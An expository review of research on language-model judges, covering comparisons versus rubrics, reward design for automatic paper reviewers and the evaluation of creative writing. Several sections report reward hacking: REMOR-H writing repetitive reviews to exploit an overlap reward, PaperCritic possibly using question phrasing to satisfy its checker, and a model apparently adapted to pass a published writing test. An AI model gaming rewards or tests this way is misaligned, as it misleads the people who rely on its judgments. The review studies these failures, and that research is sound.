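Huang and Zhou used Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates after every comparison. In their version, the winner gains 32 points multiplied by the probability it had of losing, and the loser drops by the same amount. A win between equals is worth 16 points, while a win for a 90% favourite is worth 3.2. Unlike Bradley–Terry strengths, the final ratings depend partly on the order of the comparisons. Both methods rank the works in a single order, although a model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

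Comparisons have often done better than separate scores. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) found that with enough comparisons, models identified high-impact papers much better than with ratings. But the papers they picked covered less novel topics and came from a smaller set of prestigious institutions than those human reviewers picked. Huang and Zhou note that most of that study's ratings were 6s and 7s, so ties may explain part of the advantage. In their own test, which used an old model that read only abstracts, comparisons ranked papers no better than direct ratings did. The best method also differed between the three models they tried.

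The strongest evidence for comparisons comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, such as precision and depth. On each task, 51 lawyers either scored the answers with a rubric written by experts or chose between two answers at a time.

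| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer ahead in a single judgment | 54% | 67% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The pooled figure is high because it combines about 17 judgments per task for each pair of quality levels. If a single judgment is right 67% of the time, the majority of 17 independent judgments is right about 93% of the time. Eight model judges also ranked the better answer higher more often when they compared answers than when they used the rubric.

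The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and had lawyers compare the new pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. If that holds for all the comparisons, lawyers would have chosen the better answer only about 56% of the time without the difference in length. Some of the extra length may reflect real quality, though, since a good legal analysis covers more exceptions.

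A ranking shows which works are better than others but not whether any of them is good. Like a cap on top grades, it also spreads works apart even when they are all equally strong. Including a few anchor works of known quality in the comparisons would give the ranking a fixed reference point and let a judge place a single manuscript against them.

A judge can also score several works together instead of comparing them in pairs. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o mini score papers in groups of five. These scores matched human scores slightly less well than direct ratings did, but they correlated better with later citations (0.38 versus 0.24). Some of this correlation remained after the researchers controlled for human scores. However, only 126 papers had the necessary data, and human scores predicted citations much better, with a correlation of 0.57.

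### How the wording of a rubric matters

A rubric lists the criteria for a judgment and often describes the work that earns each score. A full rubric for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, lists several requirements for a 5, such as a clear progression of ideas and varied sentence structure. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) quotes a shortened version that describes each score in one sentence. An essay scoring 5 "fully addresses the topic", while one scoring 4 addresses it well but leaves some points less clear.

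A more detailed rubric doesn't reliably help. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, had four models score TOEFL essays with a full rubric, a shortened one and none. Three of the models were about as accurate with the shortened rubric as with the full one, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse as the rubric became more detailed. All four models are now old. A description such as "well organised" may add little if the model already associates a 5 with good organisation but has a different threshold for it than human graders do.

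Seemingly harmless changes to a rubric can change how severely judges score. Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics and checked whether the judges kept the same order from lenient to severe. The order mostly held in Portuguese (Kendall correlation of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate scores also shifted the judges' average scores for the same Portuguese essays, in one case by 0.79 standard deviations. Anchor scores collected with one rubric are therefore unsafe to use with another.

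### Merits that a rubric leaves out

A more basic objection to rubrics is that whoever writes one must decide in advance what counts as good. Suppose a lawyer wins a case with an argument the rubric's writer never considered. The brief may earn no points for it, while a routine brief that covers every expected issue gets full marks. Yang and colleagues cite a long line of education researchers who argue that experienced assessors recognise qualities they can't list beforehand, such as persuasiveness and creativity. The problem is probably worse in fiction, where much of a critic's taste is hard to put into words.

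A total score can depend heavily on the choice of criteria. In a small Korean experiment, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three literature undergraduates used a 100-point rubric to mark six essays by students and 24 by models. The models' essays scored 18 points higher on average. According to the study, this doesn't mean they were better written in every respect, because the total reflects a narrow set of formal criteria.

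The legal rubrics had a related weakness. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A criterion that almost every competent answer meets can't separate good answers from excellent ones, even if it is essential. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, its deductions for faults also cancelled out much of the better answers' lead. Ignoring the deductions improved the ranking substantially.

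Unforeseen merits may not explain the lawyers' results, however. The rubrics may have covered different qualities from the six that the researchers varied in the answers. Less experienced lawyers also did better with comparisons, although they presumably have less unspoken expertise for a rubric to leave out, so comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one.

Rubrics also help authors revise, because a low mark for structure shows them where to look, which the result of a comparison alone doesn't. Yang and colleagues suggest combining rubrics with comparisons, for instance by giving judges a rubric to guide their comparisons. Developers could also add an open criterion for merits that the rubric doesn't mention, but a model that praises too easily would probably find such merits in every manuscript.

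## Training signals for reviewers of scholarly work

Rubrics, scales and comparisons make better use of a model's existing judgment. Training can change that judgment, but how it changes depends on what the training rewards. Ordinary preference training favours praise, so researchers who build automatic reviewers have looked for other signals, such as expert reviews, human scores, checked criticisms and authors' replies.

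### Imitating human reviews

The simplest training signal is a human review for the model to imitate. OpenReviewer was fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Wu and colleagues attribute its performance to the choice of reviews, which covered different kinds of flaw and had balanced scores. DeepReview learned from longer worked examples, which show how to check a paper's novelty, assess it on several dimensions and then check the assessment. CycleReviewer learned to mimic human scores, and its developers used the scores it produced to reward another model for writing papers.

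Imitation rewards a model for producing words that a human reviewer would probably have written. "The paper needs more baselines" is a likely comment on almost any paper, so a model can get a lot of reward without reading closely. If a reviewer misunderstood a proof, the model learns to reproduce the misunderstanding.

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) retrained DeepReview and CycleReviewer on the same ICLR papers. It then tested both on 115 papers, each with one logical error that Dycke and Gurevych had planted. DeepReview mentioned the error in 5% of the papers and CycleReviewer in 2%.

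### Matching human scores

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for reaching the right score, whatever words it uses on the way. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, did this with a small Qwen model. They first fine-tuned it on DeepReview's examples and gave it the results of a literature search for each paper. If s is the average human score and ŝ is the model's score, the reward for accuracy is

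exp(−(s − ŝ)² / (2σ²))

An exact match earns 1, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. If σ is 1, a miss of one point earns 0.61 and a miss of three points earns 0.01.

The test used 472 papers from ICLR 2025, chosen so that their human averages were spread roughly evenly across the scale.

| Model | Mean squared error | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 12.0 | 0.16 |
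| CycleReviewer | 4.4 | 0.48 |
| DeepReview | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| ReviewRL before reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 0.34 |
| ReviewRL | 2.6 | 0.63 |

The untrained model's error is so large that giving every paper the middle value would have been better, since that would produce an error of at most 6.75 with evenly spread scores. Before reinforcement learning, ReviewRL had a smaller error than DeepReview but ranked the papers much less accurately, so a small error is poor evidence that a model can tell better papers from worse ones. Reinforcement learning barely reduced ReviewRL's error but nearly doubled its rank correlation.

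ReviewRL was worse than DeepReview at ordering pairs, getting 58% right against 64%, with ties counted as mistakes. The even spread of scores also makes ranking easier than it would be for ordinary submissions, most of which have closer scores.

When Zeng and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and began with reinforcement learning, the model gave most papers a score of about 6.

### Why matching scores narrows them

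A model that can't tell how people will score a paper minimizes its squared error by guessing near the middle. Suppose some papers look the same to the model, but people gave half of them a 4 and the other half an 8. Guessing 4 for all of them gives an average squared error of (0 + 16)/2 = 8, while guessing 6 gives 4, even though no paper scored a 6.

More generally, for papers that look the same to the model, a guess g has an average squared error of

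variance of their scores + (average of their scores − g)²

The model can't change the variance, but it can reduce the other term to zero by guessing the average. The best guess is therefore the conditional mean, the average human score given everything the model can tell about the paper.

The variance of all the human scores has two parts:

variance of scores = variance of the best guesses + average variance among papers that look the same

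If the model explains a share R² of the variance in human scores, its best guesses have a standard deviation √R² times that of the human scores. Single human reviews in Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample had a standard deviation of 1.9, so a model that explained a quarter of the variance would give scores with a standard deviation of √0.25 × 1.9 = 0.95. If both sets of scores followed normal curves centred on 5, about 57% of the human scores would round to 4, 5 or 6, compared with 89% of the model's.

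ReviewRL's reward differs slightly from squared error. The best guess under it is close to the average score when σ is large and close to the most common score when σ is small. ProReviewer uses absolute error, for which the best guess is the median. If the possible scores have a symmetric distribution with one peak, the average, median and most common score are the same, so all these rewards narrow the predicted scores equally.

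Some of this narrowing is not compression in the linear model's sense. The 2014 NeurIPS scores imply that reviewers share only about 30% of the variation in a single review. If the shared part is the paper's quality and the rest is noise, a perfect judge could explain only 30% of the variance, and its scores would have a standard deviation of 1.04. They would still rise one point for each point of quality, so b would be 1.

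A model that explains 25% of the variance has a b of 0.25/0.30 = 0.83, which is mild compression. If it explains only 5%, b falls to 0.17. The model's inability to recognise quality therefore compresses its scores, while the reviewers' noise only makes human scores look wide by comparison. Training on the average of several reviews makes the training signal less noisy but doesn't change the best guess.

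Zeng and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by removing some papers with average scores between 5 and 6 from the training data and repeating papers with extreme scores. Having fewer middling papers in the data makes more extreme guesses optimal. This rebalancing helped only partly by itself, but combined with fine-tuning it produced scores across the whole scale. The same guesses would probably be too extreme for ordinary submissions, where middling papers are common. ReviewRL's test set could not reveal this problem because its scores were evenly spread.

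### Rewards for the text of a review

Rewarding only the score did nothing for the written critique. With that reward alone, ReviewRL's reviews remained as generic as they had been after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues therefore had a model judge compare each new review with a reference review, and set the total reward to

0.5 × score and format reward + 0.5 × judge's preference

The judge's preference is 1 if it prefers the new review and 0 otherwise. Another model judge rated the final reviews 4.18 out of 5 for analytical depth, compared with 3.99 before reinforcement learning and 3.96 without the preference reward. The gain is small, and both judges may simply like longer or more detailed reviews.

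Fang and colleagues combined similar rewards with a different way of reading. ProReviewer, with 8 billion internal settings, reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of claims to check, open questions and notes. After each section it decides what to read next, and it can return to an earlier claim when new evidence contradicts it. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. The reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

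- validity, which is −1 for an invalid step, such as citing a log entry that doesn't exist, and otherwise 0;
- completeness, the share of four required elements that are present (a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score);
- quality, the average of a model judge's marks for technical depth and for grounding in the paper;
- score match, which on a scale from 1 to 10 is 1 − |s − ŝ|/9.

ProReviewer's score match averaged 0.88 on 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers, so its scores were off by about 1.1 points on average. Giving every paper the same middling score would probably have done about as well, so this result is no evidence that ProReviewer can distinguish strong papers from weak ones.

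ProReviewer mentioned 27% of the planted logical errors. The best prompted system, which ran on a model about 50 times larger, mentioned 21%, and a version of ReviewRL that Fang and colleagues rebuilt mentioned 17%. The rebuilt version had the same base model, training stages and reward functions as ProReviewer, so the improvement over it probably comes from the way ProReviewer reads papers. Reinforcement learning can only favour reviews that the model sometimes writes, and a model that skims a paper will rarely write one that identifies a contradiction between two sections.

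The test did not count false alarms, but two human reviewers separately checked 120 of the strengths and weaknesses that ProReviewer listed. The cited log entries supported 98% of them, but 13% of the entries misrepresented the paper, for instance because the model had read the wrong column of a table. ProReviewer also recorded some planted errors in its log but left them out of the review.

Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning was more basic. It raised the share of valid, correctly formatted reviews from 29% to 99%.

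### Counting kinds of sentence

A reward can also be computed without assessing the paper's merits. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) used a classifier to label each sentence of a review for eight features: criticism, praise, examples, importance, methods, presentation, results and suggestions. The reward is the sum of the shares of sentences with each feature, plus a measure of how much the review's wording overlaps with the manuscript's.

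This sum does not measure whether the criticism is true or the praise deserved. The sentence "The important results in Section 4 are clearly presented, but the method needs a stronger baseline, for example a linear model" touches on all eight features and would fit thousands of papers. REMOR-U, the model trained with equal weights, earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews, scoring 0.47 for praise and 0.27 for criticism. Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred its reviews to those of a second version but did not run a blind test with human judges.

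For the second version, REMOR-H, they estimated the weights from 130 votes in which people had compared two reviews. The weights add up to 9:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overlap with the manuscript's wording | 8.67 |
| Suggestions | 0.16 |
| Importance | 0.11 |
| Each of the other six, including criticism | 0.01 |

The overlap scores are much smaller than the others, rarely above 0.1, which partly explains their large weight. Even so, an overlap of 0.1 contributes 0.87 to the reward, while criticism would contribute only 0.01 even if it made up the entire review. REMOR-H learned to write long, repetitive reviews.

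Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that people don't favour criticism, even though guidelines for reviewers ask for it. One of their estimates of the weight for criticism was negative before they required the weights to be positive. This is weak evidence about people's preferences because it rests on only 130 votes, but it shows how easily fitting a reward to votes can remove the incentive for criticism.

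Equal weights don't keep criticism from declining either. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), a later system, kept the nine features and added rewards for agreeing with supplied notes about a paper's figures and novelty. Criticism was the only feature that declined during training. It tended to fall as praise and agreement with the novelty notes rose, so training increased the easier features at the expense of criticism. The added rewards may not have worked as intended, because reviews agreed with the novelty notes most often when neither reward was in use.

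### Finding flaws without inventing them

Testing each criticism separately makes it harder for a model to earn rewards for style. OpenAI tried this on code in 2024 with CriticGPT. People inserted bugs into programs and described them, so OpenAI knew what a good critique should mention. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT on human preferences between critiques. It could make CriticGPT find more bugs, but CriticGPT then also reported more problems that didn't exist.

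Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, built this trade-off into the reward for a reviewer of research papers. They asked seven AI researchers to rate criticisms of papers and explain their ratings. Setting aside matters such as novelty and clarity, they derived two requirements:

- A review point is sound if its premises are correct, according to the paper or to knowledge in the field.
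- A review point is substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that one of the paper's main claims, or its central evidence, may not hold.

The criticism "The authors never tested their method on a second dataset" is unsound if they did, even though such an omission would be serious. "Equation 3 has a missing bracket" may be sound, but it is hardly substantive.

Ryu and colleagues drew their training data from 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. They extracted the criticisms in the human reviews, added others written by GPT-5.2, and kept 23,215 that concerned whether the papers' claims hold up. GPT-5.4 then rated each criticism's soundness, its severity, and how directly it challenged a main claim. It rated 27% of the criticisms sound and substantive, 28% sound but not substantive, and 45% not sound, including any it was unsure about.

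Three experts rated 226 of the points to check these labels. GPT-5.4's labels correlated with each expert's at 0.62 on average, and the experts' labels correlated with each other's at 0.60. The model's labels therefore agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts' agreed with each other, though the agreement was not very close in either case.

The published shares imply that GPT-5.4 judged about 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms sound and substantive, but only 12% of the human ones. GPT-5.2's criticisms may have been better, since its instructions asked for concerns that mattered to the main contributions, but GPT-5.4 may also favour the reasoning of a closely related model. GPT-5.4 judged only about 42% of the human criticisms it assessed to be sound, whereas in the study with 45 scientists, even the worst human reviewers' criticisms were correct 79% of the time. That gap is large, though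 the papers were different and many of the points GPT-5.4 rejected were merely uncertain.

### How the F1 reward works

Ryu and colleagues reward a whole review for two things. Precision is the share of its points that are sound and substantive. Recall is the share of the sound and substantive points in the dataset for that paper that the review covers. To count as covered, a known point needs a match in the review that makes the same criticism at least as specifically. The reward is the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

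F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a paper has four known criticisms that are sound and substantive:

| Review | Points made | Sound and substantive | Known criticisms covered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe objection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| Every possible objection | 8 | 3 | 3 | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| A careful selection | 4 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The single safe objection would score 62.5% on the ordinary average of precision and recall. Its F1 is only 40% because a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

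Training started from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The model was first fine-tuned on the sound and substantive points. It then wrote six reviews of each paper at a time, and training made the reviews with higher F1 scores more likely. Running GPT-5.4 throughout would have been expensive, so smaller models checked the points and matched them with the known criticisms.

### PaperCritic's results

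On 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, PaperCritic outscored much larger models that had only been given instructions:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| Base model after fine-tuning only | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 |
| Base model | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |

Ryu and colleagues averaged the F1 scores of individual papers, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two. Claude Opus 5 covered far more of the known criticisms than PaperCritic did, but more of its points were wrong or minor. An author who wants to hear every serious objection, and has time to discard the other points, might still prefer Claude Opus 5.

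The 95% interval for PaperCritic's lead is 0.3 to 11.8 points over Claude Opus 5 and −0.8 to 12.6 points over DeepSeek. The lead over DeepSeek could therefore be due to chance, though it grew to 11 points when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced GPT-5.4 as the grader. The comparison doesn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

In the same experiment, Ryu and colleagues trained the same base model with two other rewards: a judge's preference between whole reviews, as in ReviewRL, and word overlap with reference criticisms. Neither version's F1 exceeded 23.7. The test favours PaperCritic, whose reward measures almost the same thing, but its lead of more than 21 points is too large to ignore.

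Removing parts of the reward shows what each contributes:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No reward for coverage | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check for soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check for substance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

Without the reward for coverage, the model learned to make safe points and missed most of the known problems. Without the soundness check, it covered slightly more of them but also raised many false objections, much as CriticGPT did when OpenAI pushed it to find more bugs. Replacing the trained soundness checker with an untrained model of the same size also reduced F1, to 19.7.

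PaperCritic also learned to use the phrase "Can you", which suits its reward. The phrase appears in 72% of its points, for example in a request for evidence that a proposed defence works as described, and in none of the fine-tuned model's. A question asserts less than an accusation, so it is less likely to rest on a false premise. Points with the phrase were sound more often than those without it, by 15.5 percentage points. The habit may improve the criticism, since an unsure reviewer should ask, but it may also be a way to satisfy the checker without understanding the paper any better.

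When PaperCritic did criticize notation, it was often wrong. In one review, its proposed replacement for an equation was identical to the original.

### What PaperCritic leaves out

PaperCritic does not score papers, recommend decisions, or assess novelty, interest or clarity. Its reward could still, in principle, lead to discriminating reviews. If a strong paper has only one serious weakness, a review that lists only that weakness gets an F1 of 100%, while one that adds seven bad criticisms gets 22%.

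PaperCritic did not learn to stop adding criticisms. Ryu and colleagues graded at most eight points per review, and the model supplied an average of 7.98. It therefore makes about eight criticisms of nearly every paper, and at a precision of 47%, about four of them are sound and substantive. A reader can't tell a strong paper from a weak one by the number of criticisms. Their content might still differ between strong and weak papers, but the test didn't measure that.

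Most of the known criticisms also come from GPT-5.2, which wrote 73% of the sound and substantive points. The recall term therefore mostly rewards PaperCritic for raising the same points as GPT-5.2. A valid objection that is not among the known criticisms counts towards precision but not recall.

The human evidence for PaperCritic is thin. Seven experts each compared its review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the experts had chosen at random, five or more would have preferred PaperCritic's 23% of the time. When the experts picked the best five points from each pair of reviews, 19 of the 35 came from PaperCritic.

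The skill seems to carry over to other fields. On 50 papers from the study with 45 scientists, PaperCritic's F1 was 58.7, compared with 22.7 for the base model, again with GPT-5.4 grading. Its gains on computer code and legal contracts were smaller, and it named the main planted problem in more short stories than the base model did. Size did not guarantee a better result, since a version with 8 billion parameters reached only 34.9 on the main test.

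### Learning from authors' replies

*GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses authors' public replies to ICLR reviews as a training signal, because authors know their papers better than any reviewer. GPT-4.1 split the reviews of about 19,000 papers into points and matched each one with the authors' reply. A point counts as successful if the authors agreed with it and either promised a revision or left the matter for future work.

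Mun and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful points, then trained it on preference pairs. Some pairs compared a review that had more successful points with one that had fewer. Others compared a good point with a version that a model had made worse in one respect, for instance by making it vague, false, trivial or rude. The pairs with rude versions are useful because the criticism stays the same, so they teach tact without rewarding praise.

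GoodPoint was tested using another model trained to predict how authors would reply, along with a separate check on quality. The predicted success rate rose from 8.0% to 14.7%, while GPT-5.2 reached 45.8% without such training. Thirteen researchers who judged feedback on their own papers considered 58% of GoodPoint's points valid, compared with 42% for the base model and 72% for Gemini 3 Flash. The training improved a small model, but a larger one with ordinary instructions was still better.

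An author's agreement is an imperfect sign of a good criticism. Authors who reply to reviews want the reviewers to raise their scores, so they may agree to a pointless experiment and dispute a fatal objection. They can easily agree to add a dataset, but conceding that their central claim is false would leave them little to revise. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to make requests that are easy to grant, since most of its successful suggestions that human reviewers had not made were requests for experiments on more datasets.

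The labels are also less reliable than their 87% agreement rate suggests. Two annotators judged whether authors had accepted a criticism, but one label was so common that they would have agreed as often by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). Authors' replies may therefore contain too few clear rejections to teach a model what a bad criticism looks like.

Goldberg and colleagues found that authors favour reviews that recommend acceptance. GoodPoint avoids some of this bias by excluding praise and using replies to individual criticisms. But it gives no reward for noticing that a paper cannot be fixed.

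### Rewarding critiques that improve a revision

A developer can test whether a critique helps instead of asking anyone's opinion of it. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, had a critic comment on a model's answer and then had the model revise the answer using the comments. The reward, called critique utility, is the probability that a judge prefers the revision to the original. They estimated it from five revisions per critique, counting a preferred revision as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a worse revision as 0. If the judge prefers three revisions, calls one a tie and finds one worse, the reward is (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

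One study trained critics on conversation, summaries, factual questions, mathematics and code. This training raised the average utility of critiques from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training the same critic on a judge's direct preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3%. Judges seem to be poor at guessing which critique will help, perhaps because an impressive critique may give the writer little to act on.

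A revision can be better for reasons unrelated to the critique, so these percentages should be compared with a baseline. When the models revised their own answers without a critic, the judge preferred the revision 72.6% of the time. The untrained critic's comments therefore did not help on average, while the trained critic's comments raised the rate about 8 points above this baseline.

Research papers are harder to revise than short answers. A model can rewrite an abstract but can't rerun a clinical trial, so a critique that identifies a missing control group might receive no reward, while one that suggests more confident wording might receive a large reward because model reviewers strongly prefer such wording. ActReview, a newer system from Wu and colleagues, also treats reviewing as a step towards revision and uses a rubric in its reward.

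Critique utility gives critics some incentive to leave good work alone. If an answer is already excellent, most changes make it worse and score below 0.5, while "no changes needed" should produce ties and score about 0.5. But the reward compares each text only with its own revisions, so a critic could learn to improve every manuscript it reads without learning which of two manuscripts is better.

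## Judging creative writing and training models to do it

Anyone can check a criticism of a research paper against the paper's equations and tables. There is no comparable way to check a judgment of a story, so researchers have to ask readers which of two stories is better. The apparent accuracy of a judge of fiction therefore depends on which readers they ask and how much those readers agree.

### Expert and lay readers

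Psychologists who study creativity often use the consensual assessment technique, in which experts independently rate a set of works by their own sense of what is creative instead of a rubric. If the experts agree well enough, the researchers use the pooled ratings.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, measured agreement among both experts and lay readers. They had 28 trained writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from identical instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed summary of what should happen. The researchers paired human and model excerpts with the same content. For each pair, three of the writers and five lay readers chose the better excerpt without knowing who had written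 it, and no writer judged their own work. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison. The first two rows show majority verdicts:

| | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the human excerpt over a prompted model's | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Chose the human excerpt over a fine-tuned model's | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Agreement within the group (kappa; 0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.41–0.67 | 0.07–0.22 |

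If both options were equally popular, these kappa values would mean that two experts agree on about 70% to 84% of pairs and two lay readers on 54% to 61%. If each reader also independently picks their group's usual choice with a fixed probability, then at the middle of each range, one expert is about as reliable as a majority vote of seven lay readers. But that vote would still reflect lay taste, which may differ from expert taste.

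The paper's summary describes the lay readers as consistently preferring AI writing. This is doubtful for the prompted models, because the readers chose the human writing in 44% of 150 pairs, which is only about 1.5 standard errors below half. They may have had no overall preference in those comparisons. Their preference for the fine-tuned model was much clearer.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular images. Two experts often cited the same passage as the deciding strength or flaw.

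The experts may have agreed partly because they could tell which excerpt a machine wrote. Prompted models tend towards clichés and ornate phrasing, which trained writers recognise. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed these habits, which would explain why the experts' preference reversed. The fine-tuned excerpts may also have been better. After learning that they had chosen machine prose, one writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability". Excerpts of 450 words are too short to test judgment of plot or structure.

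### Prompted models as judges

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five sets of human judgments into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs of texts. Experts judged four of the sets and crowd-workers judged the fifth. A model's overall score is the plain average of its accuracy on the five sets, and guessing gives 50%.

One set, Synthetic Mirror, always pairs a human text with a model's. Another, Style Mimic, contains only human writing. The last column leaves out Synthetic Mirror and averages the other four sets:

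| Judge | Overall | Synthetic Mirror | Style Mimic | Without Synthetic Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 7.5% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 54.3% | 39.5% | 67.3% | 58.0% |
| o1 | 51.7% | 25.8% | 68.7% | 58.2% |
| o3 | 64.3% | 67.7% | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 65.0% | 100% | 47.3% | 56.2% |
| Reward model trained on professional edits | 74.3% | 99.8% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

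The detector's perfect score means that the better text in each Synthetic Mirror pair is always the human one. GPT-4o chose it only 7.5% of the time. A judge that can't tell two texts apart would be right about half the time, so GPT-4o could clearly tell them apart but preferred the model-written text. Reversing its verdicts would have made them right 92.5% of the time. In the linear model of a judge, b is negative for these pairs.

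On the human-only pairs, o1, o3 and GPT-4o with examples reached 67% to 69%. These scores may overstate how well the models judge writing. Each pair matches an award-winning author's passage with a student's imitation of it, and a model may have recognised the published passage from training.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead tests judges against readers' votes, using 2,480 pairs of stories from the discussion site Reddit. The best judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, agreed with readers on 73% of pairs.

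Prompted judges did much worse on WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, all written by models. The researchers removed texts with grammatical or factual errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair went into the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen prompted judges, all from 2025, averaged 53.9%. The best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English.

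Judges that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 got only 48.1% in English, and the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was a negligible 0.08. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%. The scores imply that this genre had only about 23 pairs, so no single judge's score is reliable, but the judges seem to have shared a preference that the annotators didn't.

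None of these results includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5. The most recent LitBench scores are for smaller models. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six openly available reward models scored between 57% and 70%. The frontier models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Literary-sounding nonsense

More recently, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down the street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate the literary quality of each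 out of 10.

The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain version, even with their reasoning features on. They gave a high rating to one of the most extreme texts, which included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower their assessment of it.

A text with almost no meaning does not deserve high marks, though a reader might reasonably prefer a more ambitious version to the plain sentences, which are not good literature either. The AFP report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who took no part in the work, doubted that people are so different. Having human readers rate the same sentences would help settle this, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon's results suggest that trained writers would penalise the ornate versions more than lay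 readers would.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had adapted the model to recognise them. A model adapted like this can pass a published test without getting better at judging writing. Heilig also warns that developers who use models to judge other models' writing may pass the same preference on to new versions.

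### Damaged stories that models called perfect

Planting a flaw in a story makes it possible to test a model's judgment without relying entirely on taste. *Help Me Write a Story* used 326 very short stories, each in its original form and in three damaged versions: one with a random sentence deleted, one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, and one translated into German and back ten times. The researchers asked eight models for feedback and told them to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if they saw no problem.

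| Version of the story | Called perfect | Readers agreed with that verdict | AUROC against intact stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 23% | 58% | – |
| One sentence deleted | 21% | 42% | 0.51 |
| Two sentences swapped | 15% | 33% | 0.54 |
| Translated back and forth | 13% | 30% | 0.55 |

For the AUROC in the last column, "perfect" counts as a high score and anything else as a low one. By this measure, the models could barely distinguish a complete story from one with a missing sentence.

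However, some of the deletions did little harm. In a sample of the feedback, human readers agreed with 42% of the "perfect" verdicts on stories that had lost a sentence and disagreed with 42% of those on intact stories. Readers also didn't agree closely with each other on this question, so the planted flaws are an imperfect standard for checking the verdicts.

The averages also hide differences between the eight models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's figures imply that it called about 40% of intact stories and 20% of damaged ones perfect, which gives an AUROC of about 0.60. Gemini 1.5 Pro called only 7% of all stories perfect, so the fact that it made suggestions shows little about a story's quality.

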